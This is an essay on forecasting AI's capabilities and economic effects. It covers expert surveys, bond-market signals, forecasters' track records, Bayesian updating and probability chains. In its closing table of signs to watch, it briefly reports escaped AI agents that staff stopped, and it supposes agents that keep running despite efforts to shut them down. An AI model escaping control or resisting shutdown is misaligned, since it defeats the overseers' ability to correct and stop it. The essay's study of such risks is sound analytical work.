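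The same experts still expect AI to be very important. On a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank at least as high as agriculture, and another 35% chance that it would rank with electricity. The superforecasters' answers were similar, and both groups had given lower ratings nine months earlier. A 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture is hard to reconcile with a median growth forecast of 2.5%, although the panel and the Karger survey had different members.

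A short calculation reproduces Kokotajlo's date. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project introduced a method that starts from how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programming 2 times as fast, a gain of 1 over normal speed. He also estimated that this gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would need a speed-up of about 20 times, or a gain of 19. Reaching that gain takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to spring 2028. If the speed-up in August was only 1.2 times, the same method gives spring 2029.

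The project got similar dates by extrapolating trends in METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. But the three methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. They admit they may have subconsciously chosen values that fitted their views. Their August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out pauses and new laws.

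Alexander also forecasts how long adoption will take. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of office jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three years. He thinks AI will more likely than not have that ability by the end of 2036, but if the two forecasts are independent, together they imply about a one in five chance that it will be doing half of all office work by then.

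### How wording moves the answer

The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is hard to justify, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the 2023 survey the gap was even larger, with medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But the survey researchers told respondents to consider only whether automation would be feasible, and they do not know why the gap is so large. People may think of jobs that are especially hard to automate when they consider occupations, and of general progress when they consider tasks.

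The form of a question matters as well. Respondents give earlier dates when they name the year in which the chance reaches 50% than when they estimate the chance for a year that the researchers have chosen. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at 10 to 15 years for the same definition. Analysts also have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

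In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 22% said AGI already exists and 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll used a looser definition of AGI, which required AI to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. It was a small online poll, so the exact percentages mean little.

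The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted what share of its members would choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. The two differ because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its text after readers objected.

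### What interest rates imply

Investors also forecast the future when they decide what return to accept. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that markets did not expect transformative AI for decades, because long-term interest rates were low. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which raises interest rates. People who expect to die soon also save less. A standard formula combines these effects:

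*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *m*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, ρ (rho) is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of their spending, and *m* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. γ (gamma) is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

A ten-year bond bought in December 2026 pays out in December 2036, so we can use it to test expectations for this decade. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, spending normally grows by 2% a year and *m* is zero, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30% after five years, the rate would be about 17%. A 50% chance of this jump would raise the rate to only 7.7%, a 10% chance to 3.8% and a 2% chance to 3.15%. The effect shrinks quickly as the probability falls because investors value the bond mainly for the futures in which they would still need the money.

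Ten-year American government bonds yielded about 5% in early December 2026, or about 2.5% after inflation if investors expected inflation of 2.5%. Similar bonds paid more than 4% after inflation in early 2000, when nobody expected 30% growth. Bond prices are therefore strong evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth likely by 2036. But we cannot use them to tell a 2% chance from none, because budget deficits or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates by more than a 2% chance of explosive growth would.

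Investors may also be wrong, and people who disagree with them would struggle to correct the market by trading against them. Someone who expects explosive growth could borrow now and repay the debt when rich, but few lenders would offer a large loan on that basis. Someone who expects extinction has even less reason to bet on it, since nobody would be alive to collect. Interest rates could also stay low if a few people captured most of the gains, or if workers who feared for their jobs saved more.

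Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term US interest rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the simple model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. It could also mean the model leaves out something important about how people respond to AI.

Share prices suggest that investors expect AI to earn a lot of money. AI could do that while adding one percentage point a year to growth, so share prices don't contradict the bond market.

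### The record on capability since 2021

Forecasters have often underestimated AI on tests with a clear score. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which paid forecasters predicted AI results on two well-known benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included a question about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, and the institute later published the answers (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In spring 2026 its panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year.

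| What forecasters predicted | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on competition mathematics problems, mid-2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Best score on exam questions in 57 subjects, mid-2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

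Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise does not prove that a low probability was wrong. Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also moved earlier. The median in AI Impacts' surveys was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecasters and finds that all had shortened their estimates, though it considers none especially reliable. These shifts suggest that the old forecasts were too late, but they do not show that the new ones are still too late. An unbiased forecaster who expected her estimate to keep moving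 earlier would already have changed it to match.

People who follow AI closely have done better at forecasting benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project helped collect forecasts for 2025 from a group whose median forecast for when AI would beat people at every mental task was 2030. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group's combined benchmark forecasts were about right, but they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

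### Two scenarios that people can now check

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop through 2026. He predicted training runs costing $100 million, American limits on chip exports, and systems that reason through a problem in steps. He also wrote that AI assistants would become widespread in 2026. He did not expect AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts until 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human opponents in 2022.

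His worst errors were about society. He thought AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological zones, which has not happened on the scale he described. The story gave few probabilities, so nobody can say whether he was well calibrated. It is also better known than other forecasts from 2021 partly because so much of it came true.

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it gives figures for many measures. They compared these figures with what happened and calculated how fast AI was progressing relative to the scenario. Early in 2026 they put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. In August they put it at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The increase is hard to interpret because they had dropped some older predictions from the comparison. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and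 at 60%, in early 2028.

The AI Futures Project lists what its scenario, AI 2027, got right and wrong. AI 2027 correctly had AI taking over much of the coding at its fictional leading company in early 2026. It put Chinese developers about six months behind the leaders, and the project now estimates seven. It also had China's government merging its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, which has not happened. The largest error was again about public attention, which rose much less than the project expected on the survey it had chosen to measure it.

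A pace below 100% does not mean the authors were surprised. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, that median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's own was about 2030. He also notes that detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true.

The grading also covers only the part of the story that was easier to predict. Up to late 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends. In the story's 2027, AI takes over AI research and progress becomes dramatically faster. A good score so far is little evidence of whether that will happen, and the people who wrote the story are also the ones grading it.

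### Announcements by company heads

Company heads have often been too early about what AI would change:

- In April 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within a year, and within two at most. Two years later, the best systems still could not do many ordinary jobs.
- In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers did start using agents widely, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit did not rise.
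- In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In October he said this was true of most teams at Anthropic, but there is no good evidence that it was true of the software industry.

Their record on capability is better. In 2023 Amodei said that within two or three years a model might hold a conversation like a well-educated person, which was about right. In October 2025 Altman set September 2026 as the target for an automated research intern. OpenAI announced on time that it had built one, although it defined the term and measured the result itself.

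These examples come from people who make many public statements, and journalists remember the most striking ones, but the examples still fit the other evidence. Since 2021, general forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capability, while enthusiasts have mostly overestimated its effects on society. Revenue is an exception, since even enthusiasts underestimated its growth in 2025. The evidence about effects is thinner because the important economic forecasts are for 2030 or later.

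Different people usually make the two errors, so no single correction suits every forecast. Superforecasters underestimated an olympiad result, but that is not a reason to raise economists' growth forecasts, which concern AI's effect on the economy rather than its capability. Someone who relied on Musk or Altman for a date would need to move it later.

### Who is making the forecasts

Company heads know about unreleased systems, but they also need investors and staff to believe in rapid progress. Their employees have similar interests, and people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to work for an AI company. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The academics may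 know less about the newest systems, or they may have less of a stake in believing in them.

Forecasters are similarly split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study of whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Superforecasters made their reputation on short-term political questions, where assuming little change usually works well. That habit may have made their forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate, but it could still help them forecast economic growth and employment.

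The surveys have their own selection problems. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and those at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but could not adjust for interest in AI. They also gave prizes for well-argued answers instead of accurate ones, since nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet.

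## How to turn the evidence into a probability, and how sure to be

No group of forecasters has a good enough record on ten-year questions about AI for others to copy its numbers. Anyone who wants a probability has to start with base rates and adjust them for what AI systems have done since. The standard tool is Bayes' rule.

### Updating a starting estimate

Seventy years without AGI gave a 12% chance that it will arrive within ten years. As odds, that is 10 to 71. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if AGI is coming within ten years than if it is not:

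odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the evidence is five times as likely when AGI is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 50 to 71, and the probability is 50/121, or 41%. The table shows the results for other ratios and for two other starting estimates from the same family.

| Starting estimate | Half as likely | Twice as likely | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 1.3% | 5% | 12% | 35% |
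| 12% | 7% | 22% | 41% | 74% |
| 22% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 85% |

The starting estimate matters a great deal. Evidence that takes one forecaster from 12% to 41% only brings another from 2.6% to 12%.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy leaves out what AI systems can do, how they compare with the brain and what AI researchers expect, so a forecaster can include all of that in the likelihood ratio. But one who starts from the report's prior based on computation has already used the growth in computing power and should not count it again.

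Past failure to build AGI is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300, seventy years without success reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that anyone whose starting estimate is below about 5% must be relying mainly on the belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### What could justify each ratio

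A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if AGI is coming by 2036 with how probable it is otherwise, and people often forget the second probability. For example, METR's time horizon rose from minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years. Such progress is unsurprising if AGI is coming by 2036, but it could also happen if AGI is much further away. AI improved quickly at chess and Go without becoming general, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Suppose the probability of this progress is 90% if AGI is coming by 2036 and 45% if it is much further away. The likelihood ratio is then 2.

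A ratio of 5 would require the second probability to be only 18%. The best argument for a ratio that high is that recent systems are much more general than a Go program. The same models write software and solve research-level mathematics, and they have probably helped Anthropic improve its models faster. The best argument against it is that these models still fail at a fair number of short tasks.

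Evidence can have a likelihood ratio of 20 only if it would appear in at most one in 20 futures without AGI by 2036. A system that worked unsupervised for months in many kinds of job might be evidence that strong, but nothing measured by late 2026 comes close. A ratio between 2 and 5 is easier to defend, and raises the probability from 12% to 22–41%.

Running the calculation backwards gives the ratio that another forecast implies. Starting from 12%, a forecaster needs a ratio of about 7 to reach 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 somewhat below 20%, which implies a ratio below 1.8 from the same starting point. Their demanding definition of AGI explains some of the difference.

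### Counting related evidence twice

METR's horizons, Epoch's index and the record scores in mathematics mostly reflect the same improvement in the same models. Suppose each alone would justify a ratio of 2. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8, and a probability of 53%. But if the index and the mathematics scores add nothing to what the horizons already show, the ratio should stay at 2 and the probability at 22%.

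The solution is to ask how much each piece of evidence adds once the earlier ones are known. If the index and the mathematics scores each contribute a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is 2.9 and the probability is 29%. Expert forecasts overlap with this evidence too, because many experts moved their dates earlier after seeing the same results.

Evidence against AGI should be weighed in the same way. None of the six models Hong tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If that result were half as likely with AGI on the way as without it, it would lower a probability of 29% to 17%.

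### Chains of conditions

A probability for AGI is not yet a probability for mass unemployment or explosive growth, which need further conditions to hold. The chance that several conditions all hold is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

If six conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 26%. If a single cause makes them all hold or fail together, the chance is 80%. Most real sets of conditions fall in between. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes reliable, and each condition has a 95% chance if it does and a 65% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but if they are otherwise independent, the chance that all six hold rises to 41%.

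People often mistakenly judge a detailed story more probable than a simple one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the shorter one as ruling out an invasion.

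Each of the many details in Citrini's memo likewise makes the whole story less probable, so some economic crisis caused by AI is more likely than the particular one it describes.

Splitting a claim into many steps can produce the opposite error, a probability that is too low. Some forecasters call this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability above 90%, even when it is almost certain. Ten steps at 90% each give a total of about 35%, while ten at 99% give about 90%. People also forget to revise their general view when they assume that earlier steps have happened. For example, someone may doubt that AI will soon do most office work. When she assumes that it does, she should also assume that she has been too cautious about AI in general, and raise some of her later estimates.

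The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a chain like this in 2021 to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI by 2070. He multiplied the chances of six conditions, which ranged from 40% to 95%, and got about 5%. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The revision shows how far a product can move when someone reconsiders the parts, though it doesn't show that the multiplication misled him.

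A chain also covers only one route to an outcome. Adding other routes is right in principle but just as easy to abuse. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs, even if nobody has a good reason to put any of them as high as 10%. It helps to estimate the outcome directly as well, and to look for a mistake if the two estimates are far apart.

### A worked example: unemployment above 10%

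Suppose the question is whether American unemployment will average more than 10% for a full year by the end of 2036, mainly because of AI. From 4% in November 2026, the rate would have to rise by more than six percentage points, slightly more than the five-point threshold for mass unemployment. The values in the table are illustrative, and each one assumes that the links above it hold.

| Link | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this link changes |
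|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2033, AI can do most office jobs as cheaply and reliably as people | 15% | 40% | 80% | 0.8–4% |
| By 2036, employers have replaced a large share of their office workers | 5% | 25% | 60% | 0.4–4.8% |
| Displaced workers find few new jobs but keep looking | 20% | 40% | 70% | 1–3.5% |
| The government and the Federal Reserve do not prevent a year above 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 1.2–3.2% |
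| All four | 0.05% | 2% | 27% | |

The second link adds the most uncertainty to the final probability. Because the links are multiplied together, the effect of each link's range depends on the ratio of its high value to its low one. That ratio is 12 for the second link and about five for the first, although the second link's range is narrower in percentage points. The second link's middle value is Scott Alexander's estimate of the chance that adoption would take less than three years.

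The third link depends heavily on whether displaced workers keep looking for work. At the pessimistic end of economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress, 54.7% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The share was 62.6% in 2025. If all the people who account for that fall kept looking for work, and unemployment among everyone else stayed at 4%, the overall unemployment rate would be about 16%. If they all stopped looking, it would be 4%.

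The fourth link depends partly on which policies governments choose. Karger and colleagues found that 72% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 14% supported a job guarantee, which would reduce unemployment more directly. They also cite a study which found that an American programme for workers displaced by trade shortened spells of unemployment by almost four months on average, though retraining helps only if there are jobs to train for.

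The low and high totals exaggerate the uncertainty if the links are independent, since the four values are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But the links probably aren't independent, because very capable AI would both make replacement more attractive and make new jobs harder to find.

The chain also omits a route through an ordinary recession, in which firms lay people off and then use less capable AI to avoid rehiring them. If a recession by 2036 has a 70% chance, and AI has a 3% chance of turning it into a year of unemployment above 10%, this route adds about 2 percentage points. That doubles the estimate to 4%, a bigger change than most adjustments within the original chain would make.

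### Averaging across models of the world

The links are easier to judge together if the forecaster first separates three scenarios. In the slow-adoption scenario, AI improves but firms take decades to reorganise. In the trend-continues scenario, AI keeps improving at a steady rate and spreads somewhat faster than computers did. In the strong-research-feedback scenario, AI speeds up its own development and can soon do most jobs. The numbers below are again illustrative.

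| Model | Weight | Unemployment above 10% because of AI | World growth in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 50% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Continued trend | 35% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Research feedback | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Weighted average | | About 5% | 5.3% |

Using only the most probable model would put the chance of such unemployment at 0.5%, about a ninth of the average. Almost two-thirds of the average comes from the research feedback model, even though it has the smallest weight. Changing the weights to 70%, 25% and 5% lowers the estimate to about 2%, while changing them to 30%, 40% and 30% raises it to about 8%.

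Averaging also widens the range of outcomes. The average growth rate of 5.3% is a poor summary because none of the models predicts anything very close to it. A forecaster who gave only that number would hide the disagreement over whether growth stays near 3% or rises far above anything on record. It is better to report the range and the weights along with the average.

Davidson reached his 8% in a similar way. He gave 30% of the initial weight to each of three models, based on years, research and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights because AGI had not yet arrived. For example, if two models start with equal weight and gave 50% and 90% chances of no AGI by today, their weights become 36% and 64%. His low estimate of 1% gave no weight to computation and 20% to AGI being impossible. His high estimate of 18% gave computation 40% and mostly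 started the count in 2000. He chose these initial weights by intuition, so the result still depends on his judgement.

### What overconfidence costs

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is

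p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecast's average Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts. The first comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for being wrong about the chance. If the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average and a forecast of 95% scores 0.36. Confident dismissal is penalized just as much. If the true chance is 40%, a forecast of 40% scores 0.24 on average and a forecast of 5% scores 0.36.

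Because the penalty depends on the square of the error, small errors raise it only slightly. Saying 50% when the true probability is 60% adds just 0.01 to the expected penalty. A forecaster who is unsure whether the evidence justifies 30% or 40% therefore loses little by choosing 35%, but a lot by rounding to zero or one.

A single result can still make the overconfident forecaster look better. When an event with a 60% chance happens, the person who said 95% scores 0.0025 and the person who said 60% scores 0.16. In 2036 some people who made extreme predictions will have been right, but their success will be weak evidence of good judgement. Scores become informative over many questions, but forecasts of AGI, growth and unemployment are likely to be wrong together, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent forecasts would. Comparisons are also fair only when people answer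 the same questions. Muehlhauser writes in his review for Open Philanthropy that people who forecast sport or the weather may score better simply because their questions are easier.

The Brier score is also a weak guide to forecasts of rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance, a forecast of 0.01% scores only 0.0004 worse on average than a forecast of 2%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes such errors more. If the catastrophe occurred, this score would be 3.9 for the forecast of 2% and 9.2 for the forecast of 0.01%.

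### Whether these questions have a useful number

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound way to calculate them. A casino faces risk, while someone starting a new kind of business faces uncertainty. Researchers now call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on how a system works or how likely its outcomes are.

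Sarma and colleagues place AGI forecasts in this category. Because AGI has never arrived, nobody has a record of predicting it correctly, and accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over. There is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more here than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Researchers may not even agree on what would count as evidence, in which case more data might not settle the argument.

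Forecasts can also change what they predict. The chip industry turned Moore's law, an observation about how quickly chips were improving, into a schedule that companies felt they had to meet. A forecast that AGI is near can attract investment that brings it closer, or persuade governments to slow its development.

Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Governments can likewise look for measures that would help in many futures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems.

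This is good advice, but planners still need probabilities. They cannot prepare for everything, and leaving a scenario out means treating it as too unlikely to matter. Decisions also imply probabilities. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would prevent $50 billion of losses is acting as if those losses had less than a 2% chance of happening. Stating the probability at least lets other people challenge it.

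Often a rough range is enough. If the chance of AI pushing unemployment above 10% is between 2% and 8%, that $1 billion is worth spending almost anywhere in the range. If the measure would prevent only $20 billion of losses, it breaks even at 5%, so the decision depends on whether the chance is above or below that. Better evidence would then be worth paying for, but waiting for it would delay preparation, and Sarma and colleagues point out that expanding unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work.

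Knight's objection is strongest against precise figures. The average in the table of models is 4.65% before rounding, but the inputs do not justify even one decimal place. It is more honest to write "probably between 2% and 8%, mostly because of research feedback", which also shows readers which assumption to dispute.

### Signs to watch by the end of 2028

Forecasters should decide in advance what would change their minds, because surprises are easy to explain away. They should also expect their upward and downward revisions to balance out on average. Suppose a forecaster puts AGI by 2036 at 30% and sees a 25% chance of a breakthrough by 2028 that would raise her estimate to 60%. If the breakthrough does not come, her estimate has to fall to 20%, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. A forecaster who would raise her estimate after a breakthrough but not lower it without one is making a mistake.

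Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research. They warn against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, because AI has already passed several that once seemed remarkable and people still argue about what they meant. The signs below should therefore shift a forecast by an amount that depends on how surprising they would be otherwise.

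| Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Raise it if, by the end of 2028 | Lower it if, by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | OpenAI's agents succeed on about 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours | Agents finish projects lasting weeks without help in ordinary companies | Agents still often fail at tasks lasting under an hour |
| AGI by 2036 | Models are weaker at judgement than at coding | Larger training runs bring large gains on unfamiliar tasks with no clear score | Gains remain limited to tasks that are easy to score |
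| Explosive growth | Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before | Progress keeps accelerating at several companies without faster growth in computing power | The pace levels off or falls back |
| Faster but not explosive growth | 37% of firms report an effect on profit | The share passes half, and national productivity growth rises for several years | The share stays near 37% although more firms use AI |
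| Mass unemployment | Young workers in exposed jobs have lost ground, but experienced workers have not | Employment of experienced workers in those jobs falls too | The gap among young workers closes |
| Investment bust | OpenAI's sales have stalled near $50 billion a year | Sales at several AI companies stall while their debts grow | Sales grow fast enough to cover the cost of data centres |
| War dominated by autonomous weapons | A few reported cases of drones choosing targets | Recovered drones show that this has become routine | Armies stay with terminal guidance, or find reliable defences against autonomous drones |
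| Severe harm from AI out of control | Escaped agents stopped soon after staff recognised the problem | Agents keep running despite serious efforts to shut them down | Independent checks find fewer escapes even as models improve |
| Severe harm from biological misuse | A small trial found no clear benefit to beginners from mid-2025 models | A larger trial finds that newer models help beginners a great deal | A larger trial again finds little or no benefit |
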